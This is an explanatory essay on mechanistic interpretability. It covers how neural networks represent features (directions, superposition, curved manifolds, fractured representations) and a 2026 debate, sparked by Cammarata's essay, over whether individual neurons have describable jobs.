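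| A curved or many-dimensional region | Activations for different ear angles form an ordered curve | Someone can draw a curve through points that the network treats as unconnected |
| A variable that the network uses downstream | Overwriting the variable changes later steps as the proposed algorithm predicts | Nobody knows the algorithm in advance |

Human concepts are often too easy to find in the activations. The pixels already contain the ear shape, so a powerful enough program could read it from them directly, and we would learn little about the network from the program's success on a hidden layer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that arbitrarily complicated translations can match practically any network to any algorithm. Decoding is therefore better evidence when the decoder is simple.

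Defining features as human concepts is also too narrow, because a network might use a property of proteins or fur that no person has noticed. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, rejected the definition for this reason. They also rejected the idea that any function of the input is a feature, since "cat plus car" would then count as much as "cat". They preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and admitted that this was slightly circular. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as units of representation that cannot be split into simpler independent factors.

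Features have to be separable to serve as the variables of an algorithm. They need clear boundaries, so that we can say which part of the activations holds ear shape. They need a causal role, so that changing this part during a forward pass changes the scores the way different ears would. Each feature must also be able to vary while the others stay fixed. If every change to the network's ear-shape variable also changed its fur-length variable, the network would have one variable for a mixture of the two.

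The essay *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* describes a network whose number of features is unclear. The network sorts pictures into red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs and blue cubes. We could describe one of its layers with two features, colour and shape, or with four, one for each kind of object. We could even list its response to every picture. One reason to prefer colour and shape is that they vary independently, whereas an object can be only one of the four kinds. But the essay argues that the four-way description can still be useful, for instance to someone who wants to test each kind of object separately.

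### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. Under this hypothesis, a layer's activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x₁, x₂, … are the features' values and W₁, W₂, … are their directions. The features can be complicated functions of the picture, because the hypothesis only concerns how a layer stores them. Elhage and colleagues gave a practical reason to expect such storage, which is that each neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum and so can pick out a direction in one step, while a quantity stored in a more complicated way might take several layers to recover.

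A single neuron is a special case of a direction. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which may encourage features to align with neurons during training, but researchers still disagreed in 2026 about how often they do.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, and the survey reports several. One is a recurrent network that represents a token's position by a point's distance from the centre instead of by the point's direction. The weak version is very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linearity is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

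Their survey includes an example of why failing to find a feature is weak evidence that a network has none. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained on the moves of Othello, a board game with black and white pieces. Linear decoders for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, which suggested that the network stored the board in some non-linear way. Accuracy rose to 99% in the fourth layer when the decoders were instead used to distinguish the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. The network did store the board linearly, but in terms that the investigators had not tried at first.

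### More features than neurons

A layer with n neurons can hold at most n directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than this by letting the directions overlap. For example, take three features, each 0 or 1, and a layer with two neurons. The features' directions are three arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

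w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product of two arrows, found by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results, measures how much they overlap. Here it is −0.5 for any two different arrows and 1 for an arrow with itself. The layer stores h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃, so its first neuron holds x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃. This neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several features. To read feature i, the next layer computes ReLU(wᵢ · h).

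If only feature 1 is active, h equals w₁. Its dot products with the three arrows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, so the readout is 1, 0, 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the readout for each is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1, while the readout for feature 3 is correctly 0. If all three are active, the arrows cancel and every readout is 0, the same as when no feature is active.

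The arrangement therefore works well if features are sparse, which means that each is rarely active. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. When two are active, the squared errors add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and when all three are active they add up to 3. The average error is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

Alternatively, the layer could give features 1 and 2 a neuron each and ignore feature 3. Its average error would then be p, because it is wrong by 1 whenever feature 3 is active. At p = 0.5, superposition is slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.5. At p = 0.01, superposition has an error of about 0.00015 against 0.01, 66 times smaller. The two errors are equal at about p = 0.46.

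Real layers have far more than two dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues noted that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network with hundreds of neurons in a layer could therefore give thousands of features their own directions, each overlapping only slightly with the others.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would find such arrangements. Their small networks compressed a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx, then tried to reconstruct the original as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of biases. The training penalty gave some features more weight than others. With five features and two dimensions, what the network learned depended on sparsity:

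- When features were often active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three.
- When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

Opposite directions have a dot product of −1, so ReLU removes the interference when only one of the two is active. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a dot product of about +0.31, which ReLU lets through unless a negative bias cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also found that networks switched abruptly between ignoring a feature and storing it, and that they could compute absolute values on features in superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) later showed, using a similar model, that weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, changes the amount of superposition,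 so the amount depends on training as well as on the data.

These experiments showed that superposition can happen, but they supplied the features as inputs, so they could not show that a network trained on photographs has features to superpose. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that superposition occurs either. Bereska and Gavves list two other possible causes. A layer might have no more features than neurons but store them along directions that don't align with individual neurons, or noise during training, such as randomly switching neurons off, might spread one feature across several neurons. If superposition does occur in a real network, sparse autoencoders are meant to find the overlapping directions.

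### Circles and curves

Some quantities don't fit on a single direction. An edge looks the same after turning 180 degrees, so a classifier that tracks its angle should treat 179 degrees as close to 1 degree. These values are at opposite ends of a line but close together on a circle. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) uses the term "feature manifold" for a low-dimensional shape of this kind, such as a curve or a surface, that corresponds to a particular concept.

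The best-known example is in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2025), which found that language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. Engels and colleagues had to rule out that the circle was just two ordinary features plotted against each other. As Bereska and Gavves explain, they called a multidimensional feature irreducible if it cannot be split into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A circle passes this test because each horizontal coordinate allows at most two vertical ones. Latitude and longitude would fail if places were spread evenly over a rectangular map, since knowing one coordinate would not help predict the other.

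A simple decoder can also make a curve look like a straight line. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, has to count characters to predict where a line of fixed-width text will break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve that needed about six dimensions. A linear decoder still explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, which on its own would have suggested a single direction. The curve makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart than a straight line would, and it uses far fewer dimensions than giving each count its own direction. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activations in those six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model changed its prediction of where the line would break.

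Gurnee and colleagues could also describe the count with ten features, each active over a range such as 35–55 characters. Two or three are active at a time, and their strengths together specify a point on the curve. The curve and the ten features are nearly equivalent descriptions of the same activations, so the number of features in this part of the network depends on the definition of a feature.

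The circle of weekdays looks less continuous after more testing. If it were continuous, a point between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, perhaps Monday evening. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the circle in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. Adding a time of day to a sentence shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event, but moving it in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

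A network can also represent a circle without using it for the calculation that the circle seems to suit. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. This differs from the natural interpretation of Engels and colleagues' result, repeated in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, that a model works out the day five days after Friday by rotating the circle. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activations from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually gave the sum their account predicted, sometimes with an extra 100. The circle of months was present where the model processed "August", but they couldn't reliably find one where it did the addition. If a feature is a variable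 that the network uses, the number 14 is a feature of this calculation, although no month has that number.

### Might there be no separable features?

Everything so far assumes that activations divide into meaningful parts, even if the parts overlap or curve. Several philosophers and cognitive scientists doubted this assumption long before modern networks existed.

Paul Smolensky (1988), in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, contrasted ordinary programs, which apply rules to symbols that stand for concepts, with "subsymbolic" systems, in which a concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. The units follow the equations for their activations exactly, but no exact laws relate concepts to one another. Descriptions in terms of concepts are approximations, much as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. If this is true of a dog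 classifier, the rule "pointed ears and a short muzzle suggest a Pomeranian" could be roughly right in most cases without being a step that the network performs.

Smolensky's best-known example starts with a network's pattern for a cup with coffee and subtracts its pattern for a cup without coffee. The remainder represents a hot brown liquid with the shape of the cup, touching porcelain. The same subtraction for a can of coffee leaves a pattern that represents dry brown granules. The two remainders are similar, but neither is the pattern for coffee in general, because the network has no such pattern. Similarly, a classifier might represent a Pomeranian's ears and a Great Dane's ears with different patterns that have no exact part in common.

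Smolensky's example still uses features, however. Its units stand for things like "hot liquid" and "touches porcelain", which are variables finer-grained than our word "coffee". He gave good reasons to doubt that a network's variables match human concepts, but weaker ones to doubt that it has variables. Researchers can also measure how much a representation depends on context. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it steered the model's text towards the bridge. That would be unlikely if the model's patterns for the bridge had little in common from one context to the next.

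William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made a more direct argument in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to judge whether 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true or false. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus one more, "fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no single part of the second network stored the additional fact. We ordinarily think that a person can hold two beliefs that would each justify an action, yet act because of only one of them. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that it makes no sense to single out one stored statement in this way in their networks, because every weight helps to store every statement. They concluded that if human memory works the same way, beliefs as we normally think of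 them do not exist, a position called eliminativism.

People can sometimes decode facts that are spread over the same weights. Consider a memory with two inputs, one output and weights (2, 2). It outputs 2 + 2 = 4 for the input (1, 1) and 2 − 2 = 0 for the input (1, −1). To store the answer 2 for the second input, we add (1, −1) to the weights and get (3, 1). Now the outputs are 4 and 2. Both weights have changed and neither belongs to one fact, but subtracting (1, −1) removes the new fact and leaves the old one intact. So even when storing a fact changes every weight, the fact may still have a separable part, which may be a direction in the space of weights.

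This works exactly because the two inputs are at right angles and the memory is linear. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network has a non-linear hidden layer, and removing one statement from it might well disturb others. But their argument concerns lasting beliefs, which would have to be stored in the weights. A classifier's features are temporary values computed during a forward pass, and a network that stores many pieces of knowledge in the same weights could still compute distinct values from a picture.

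A network might also behave as if it had a feature that it lacks. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled a designer of chess software who complained that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early", though the program contains nothing like that rule and the tendency comes from the way it evaluates positions. Lewis Smith's essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* used such tacit representation to argue against the assumption that every property we want to know about corresponds to a feature. The chess program still has variables for pieces and positions, so the example shows only that the variable we are looking for may be missing. One commenter on Smith's essay suggested that existing techniques cannot yet distinguish a network whose features are not all linear from one whose features are all linear but mean nothing to people.

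### Fractured and entangled networks

More recent evidence comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which compares two networks that draw the same picture. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of 15. Each picture was drawn by a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the weights and wiring of the chosen networks. One lineage eventually produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in ordinary layers without changing its computation. To make the second network, they gave the same layers random weights and trained them for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error.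 The resulting skull was practically identical to the first.

The only input is a position, so plotting a neuron's activation at every pixel shows its entire behaviour in one image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons showed irregular patches, with no clear symmetry until the output. When Kumar and colleagues changed individual weights in the evolved network, one change widened the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing any of the weights they tried distorted the picture meaninglessly. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple, and trained networks that used only ReLU neurons were similarly disorganised.

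They called the trained network's representation fractured, because separate parts handle what could be one regularity, and entangled, because things that should be independent change together. If a feature must be able to vary independently, the network has no separate feature for the skull's symmetry or for its mouth.

The features might instead lie along directions that don't match single neurons. Kumar and colleagues checked this by using principal component analysis to plot the directions along which the activations varied most, and saw only slightly more order. They also changed weights along random directions, which again distorted the trained network's image of a skull but changed the evolved network's image in meaningful ways. These checks are useful but not conclusive, because principal component analysis finds directions at right angles to one another, so it cannot separate features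 in superposition, and a random direction would usually disturb many features at once even if each had its own direction.

A network that draws one picture is also an odd test of what training does in general. It is never given a new input, so nothing penalises it for handling the left and right eyes separately. A classifier has to label new pictures of dogs, which may favour reusable features. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might unify the representation, but they did not test this. They suggest that language models have the same problem, citing GPT-3, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. This evidence comes only from outputs, and they note that GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Even a fully fractured network would have parts to describe, such as one routine for each eye, but the description would be long.

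Later work suggests that the result depends partly on the network's shape and the training method. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, retrained the weights by gradient descent, and got partly symmetric neurons. They also trained a densely connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and left more orderly patterns. The effect was strongest at a particular number of layers for each picture. To measure it, they changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. Their method scored above zero on all three pictures, while three standard ways of removing weights scored zero.

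In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including two of Kumar's co-authors, changed the training penalty instead. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when its activations were hard to compress. Some of the resulting butterfly networks had neurons that were much more symmetric than those produced by ordinary training. The improvement was not consistent across random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

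## Do single neurons have describable jobs?

Much of the early work in mechanistic interpretability used InceptionV1 as a test case. This image classifier, which Google researchers published in 2014, sorts photographs into about a thousand categories. To find out what one of its neurons responds to, researchers ran many photographs through the network and looked at the ones that activated the neuron most. They also started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step to maximize the neuron's activation.

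These methods often gave a clear answer. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2012 to 2021 in which single neurons corresponded to recognisable concepts. InceptionV1 had neurons for curves, dog heads and car windows. But another of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars and became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Almost no neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret.

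Another finding seemed to explain why. In 2019, Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found an InceptionV1 neuron that detected cars and passed its output to several neurons in the next layer that otherwise detected dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" across these dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. This was the original example of superposition. Polysemantic neurons can have other causes, as the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, but this explanation convinced much of the field. It also implied that studying neurons one at a time was a waste of effort, because if a network could have packed its features together in many almost equally good ways, knowing which features share a neuron tells us almost nothing.

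Neurons in language models seemed even harder to describe. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about what the neuron did. The same year, researchers at OpenAI automated the process with GPT-4, which read passages marked with a neuron's activations and briefly described what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only that description to guess the neuron's activation on each token of a new passage. A description scored well if the guesses rose and fell with the real activations. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

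Low scores like these could mean either that the neurons have no describable jobs or that the method failed to find the right descriptions. Most researchers assumed the neurons had no describable jobs and turned to sparse autoencoders. In 2026, several groups argued that the method had failed.

### The case that networks are "already clean"

Cammarata had worked on InceptionV1 and started the OpenAI project. In October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he withdrew much of his earlier interpretation in a long, informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026). He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and labels the essay a working hypothesis.

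Storing a feature across several neurons is useful only if a later part of the network recovers it from their combined activity, as the dot products did in the example of three features in two neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing in InceptionV1 recovers the car feature from the dog neurons. He adds that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other in print. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If he is right, other V-shaped things should activate the neuron too, and cats and cars should activate it less when the V is hidden.

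Cammarata attributes the illegible last layer to the network's design, which made its later layers overflow, and to weak tools, which made the result look more chaotic than it was. He retrained the classifier with the same model size and training data, but added improvements that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons in the new version are easy to interpret.

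He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the neurons in the smallest ones covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one might have a separate neuron for each kind. If networks packed unrelated features together when they ran out of neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most arbitrary mixtures. This is probably his best evidence against arbitrary packing in image classifiers, although it depends on how strictly one judges whether a neuron is legible.

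Not every image classifier gives such results. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that AlexNet's neurons captured less of what the network did than the principal components of its activations, and were harder for people to understand. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so its neurons may be messy for the same reasons that Cammarata gives for InceptionV1's last layer, but nobody can assume that without retraining AlexNet too.

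### How neurons grow

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its job to neighbouring cases during training, and then to neighbours of those cases. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might conclude that it had two unrelated jobs.

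The risk with this idea is that a chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts, so a determined investigator could find a family resemblance in an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata addresses this by watching neurons during training to check whether the intermediate steps came first. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, which still produced messy late layers, and followed the least legible neurons he could find. They too had spread to neighboring concepts.

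His best-known figures come from Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron in a modern language model usually multiplies two numbers. One, called the gate, is a weighted sum passed through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The other is a plain weighted sum. If the gate's weighted sum is 3, SiLU turns it into about 2.86. The activation is then about 5.7 if the other sum is 2, and about −5.7 if it is −2. The neuron can therefore be strongly active with either sign. Each sign is a pole that may have its own job, so the figures are counts of poles instead of neurons.

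In preliminary audits, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, and that about 7% have two related jobs. They did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The essay reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

The 90% figure depends on several choices, as Cammarata acknowledges in a note, including whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing and how weak an activation must be to ignore. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. The auditing tool also makes mistakes. It gave the Titanic neuron some unrelated jobs because it looked only at the preceding text, but the neuron was often active because the next word was "boat". Cammarata doesn't think a single score matters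 much, and included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

### Small circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which predates the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a language model needs for a particular task. They tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 459,000 neurons in its feed-forward layers, made verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". A harder case is "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does" even though the nearest noun is plural.

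For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. A gradient-based method estimated how much each neuron affected the model's preference for the correct verb, and the highest-ranked neurons formed the circuit. Arora and colleagues then tested the circuits on 40 new pairs per pattern, using two measures:

- **Faithfulness** measures how much of the preference survives when every neuron outside the circuit is set to its average activation. A perfect circuit scores 1.
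- **Completeness** measures how much of it survives when the neurons inside the circuit are set to their averages instead. A perfect circuit scores 0, because nothing outside it should be able to do the task.

Suppose the full model scores the correct verb 4 points above the wrong one, and the gap falls to 0 when every neuron is set to its average. If the circuit alone produces a gap of 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. If the model without the circuit produces a gap of 0.2, the circuit's completeness score is 0.2/4 = 0.05.

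Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, and about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features needed about as many parts. Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders partly because those comparisons used the output of the whole feed-forward network, where a further matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Switching to the neurons' activations made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better ranking method removed the remaining difference in size.

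In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that represented intermediate steps, such as the state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons' activations. These neurons seem to have describable jobs. The agreement experiment is weaker evidence of this, because a circuit can be small even if each of its neurons also does several unrelated things in other sentences.

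### Testing descriptions of neurons

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a technical companion to the essay in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models divide the neurons in each feed-forward layer into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. They identified three ways neurons could have turned out to be useless for explanation. The neurons' effects might depend on large groups acting together, their strongest activations might have no common theme, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

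To test the first possibility, they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each forward pass. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, this would mean that the model gave the correct token about 6% less probability on average. Most of a neuron's effect comes from its extreme activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3%.

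To test the second, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later neurons used it. They grouped activations with similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for "tornado". One investigator might call this an arbitrary mixture because the words are unrelated in meaning, while another might call it an offshoot because they end in the same three letters. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but they claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions, which a short description can cover.

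AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways. First, a second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Second, it simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most such a replacement could repair. Third, a model used the descriptions to write new passages, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

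The last result is impressive because a description that merely summarised known examples would be unlikely to beat all of them. The 95% figure is easier to achieve, because telling a passage about Colorado from random text takes much less precision than telling it from a passage about Utah. All three results also concern the activations that are easiest to describe, since descriptions became less precise as activations weakened.

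It is hard to tell how much of the large apparent improvement over the 1.7% of 2023 comes from cleaner neurons and how much from better methods, because the studies used different models, describers and tests. The new tests concentrate on strong activations, and agents that run their own experiments can learn more than GPT-4 could from a fixed set of passages.

### What a neuron adds to the output

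A neuron can look confusing when we study only what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks instead at what each neuron contributes to the model's output. In a transformer, each neuron has a fixed list of outgoing weights. It multiplies this list by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that later layers read. The activation can change the size and sign of the contribution, but the contribution always lies along the same line.

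One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when the model generates text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it generates text about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of the text that activates this neuron didn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap estimated that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If the meaning had changed from layer to layer, investigators would have needed a separate dictionary for each layer.

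Shone and Dunlap found that facts are usually spread across many neurons, so many neurons must be changed to make the model get a fact wrong. The distribution of facts had been one of the main objections to studying neurons individually. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap concluded that a distributed fact can still be readable. In the network of Ramsey, Stich and Garon, by contrast, every weight helped to store every statement and no part had a meaning of its own.

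*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons were useful in practice, without training a second model to extract features. Neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output direction to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

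Whether the "John" neuron has one job depends on the criterion. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists five that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning: it is active on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or cannot be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron has a simple causal role, but the inputs that activate it are a strange collection. In 2023, researchers mostly judged neurons by their inputs, which may explain some of the disagreement with later results.

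### More neurons in larger models

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the rise in loss at the same 2.9%, instead of fixing the share of neurons to remove, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

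Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
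|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These counts are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, because all 286,000 neurons could be describable. But they make it harder to believe that describable neurons will lead to a short explanation. Arora and colleagues' circuits were far smaller because they covered one grammatical choice, whereas these neurons have to preserve the model's predictions on all kinds of ordinary text.

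The study also casts doubt on the 92.2% figure. Tigges and colleagues removed activations only from the experts that the router chose, not from a shared expert that runs on every token. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the same loss.

The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering procedure sorted the same tokens, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, but inneratom-ai had not yet tested either this or the claim that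 90% of poles have one main job.

### Unusual text

A description can also fail on text that nobody tested. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but argues that its value depends on the documents behind the results. People want to understand a model's internals largely to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. They should at least learn more from an explanation than they could from reading the prompt.

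The post suggests several harder tests, including prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt, random strings of words, tokens known to make models behave strangely, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Such inputs are rare in ordinary text, so the average loss can rise only slightly even when the errors on them are large.

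Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the explanation of a neuron can change with the dataset. If a neuron responds to both Colorado and tornadoes, an investigator whose documents never mention tornadoes will call it a Colorado neuron. Tigges and colleagues went beyond existing documents by having models write new passages from the descriptions. These passages test whether the described cause activates the neuron, but they cannot rule out other causes that the description omits.

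### Reactions from other researchers

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic responses online, including one that called it the most important AI paper of the year. The specialists cited by *Media Monitor* were more sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

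Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports his view that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. His team had already moved away from the kind of project the essay encourages. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues published in December 2025, ten months before the essay, explains that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems on which they could measure progress.

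Cammarata accepted that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the news was not a full solution and it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Potts's first complaint is weaker now that Tigges and colleagues have published experiments that go well beyond a hunch about one model, but Potts's second complaint, about the underlying problems, still applies.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because they probably measure different things. Someone could know the main job of nearly every neuron in a model and still be able to explain almost nothing the model does.

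### From neurons to an algorithm

If most neurons do have describable jobs, that is good evidence that trained networks contain features and that many of those features correspond to single neurons. It would also suggest that the disorder in the skull and butterfly networks is less typical of what training produces. But the algorithm also includes the operations that combine the features.

Suppose a dog-breed classifier has a neuron a that outputs 1 for pointed ears and a neuron b that outputs 1 for a short muzzle. Each outputs 0 otherwise. A neuron in the next layer could combine them in several ways:

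- ReLU(a + b − 1) is active only if the dog has both.
- ReLU(a + b) is active if the dog has either.
- ReLU(a − b) is active if the dog has pointed ears and does not have a short muzzle.

The descriptions of a and b are perfect in all three cases, yet the classifier treats the same dog differently. In this example, we could distinguish the cases by also describing the later neuron. But a neuron in a large model receives thousands of inputs, and a short description of when it is strongly active can fit many different rules for combining them, especially if the description ignores weak activations.

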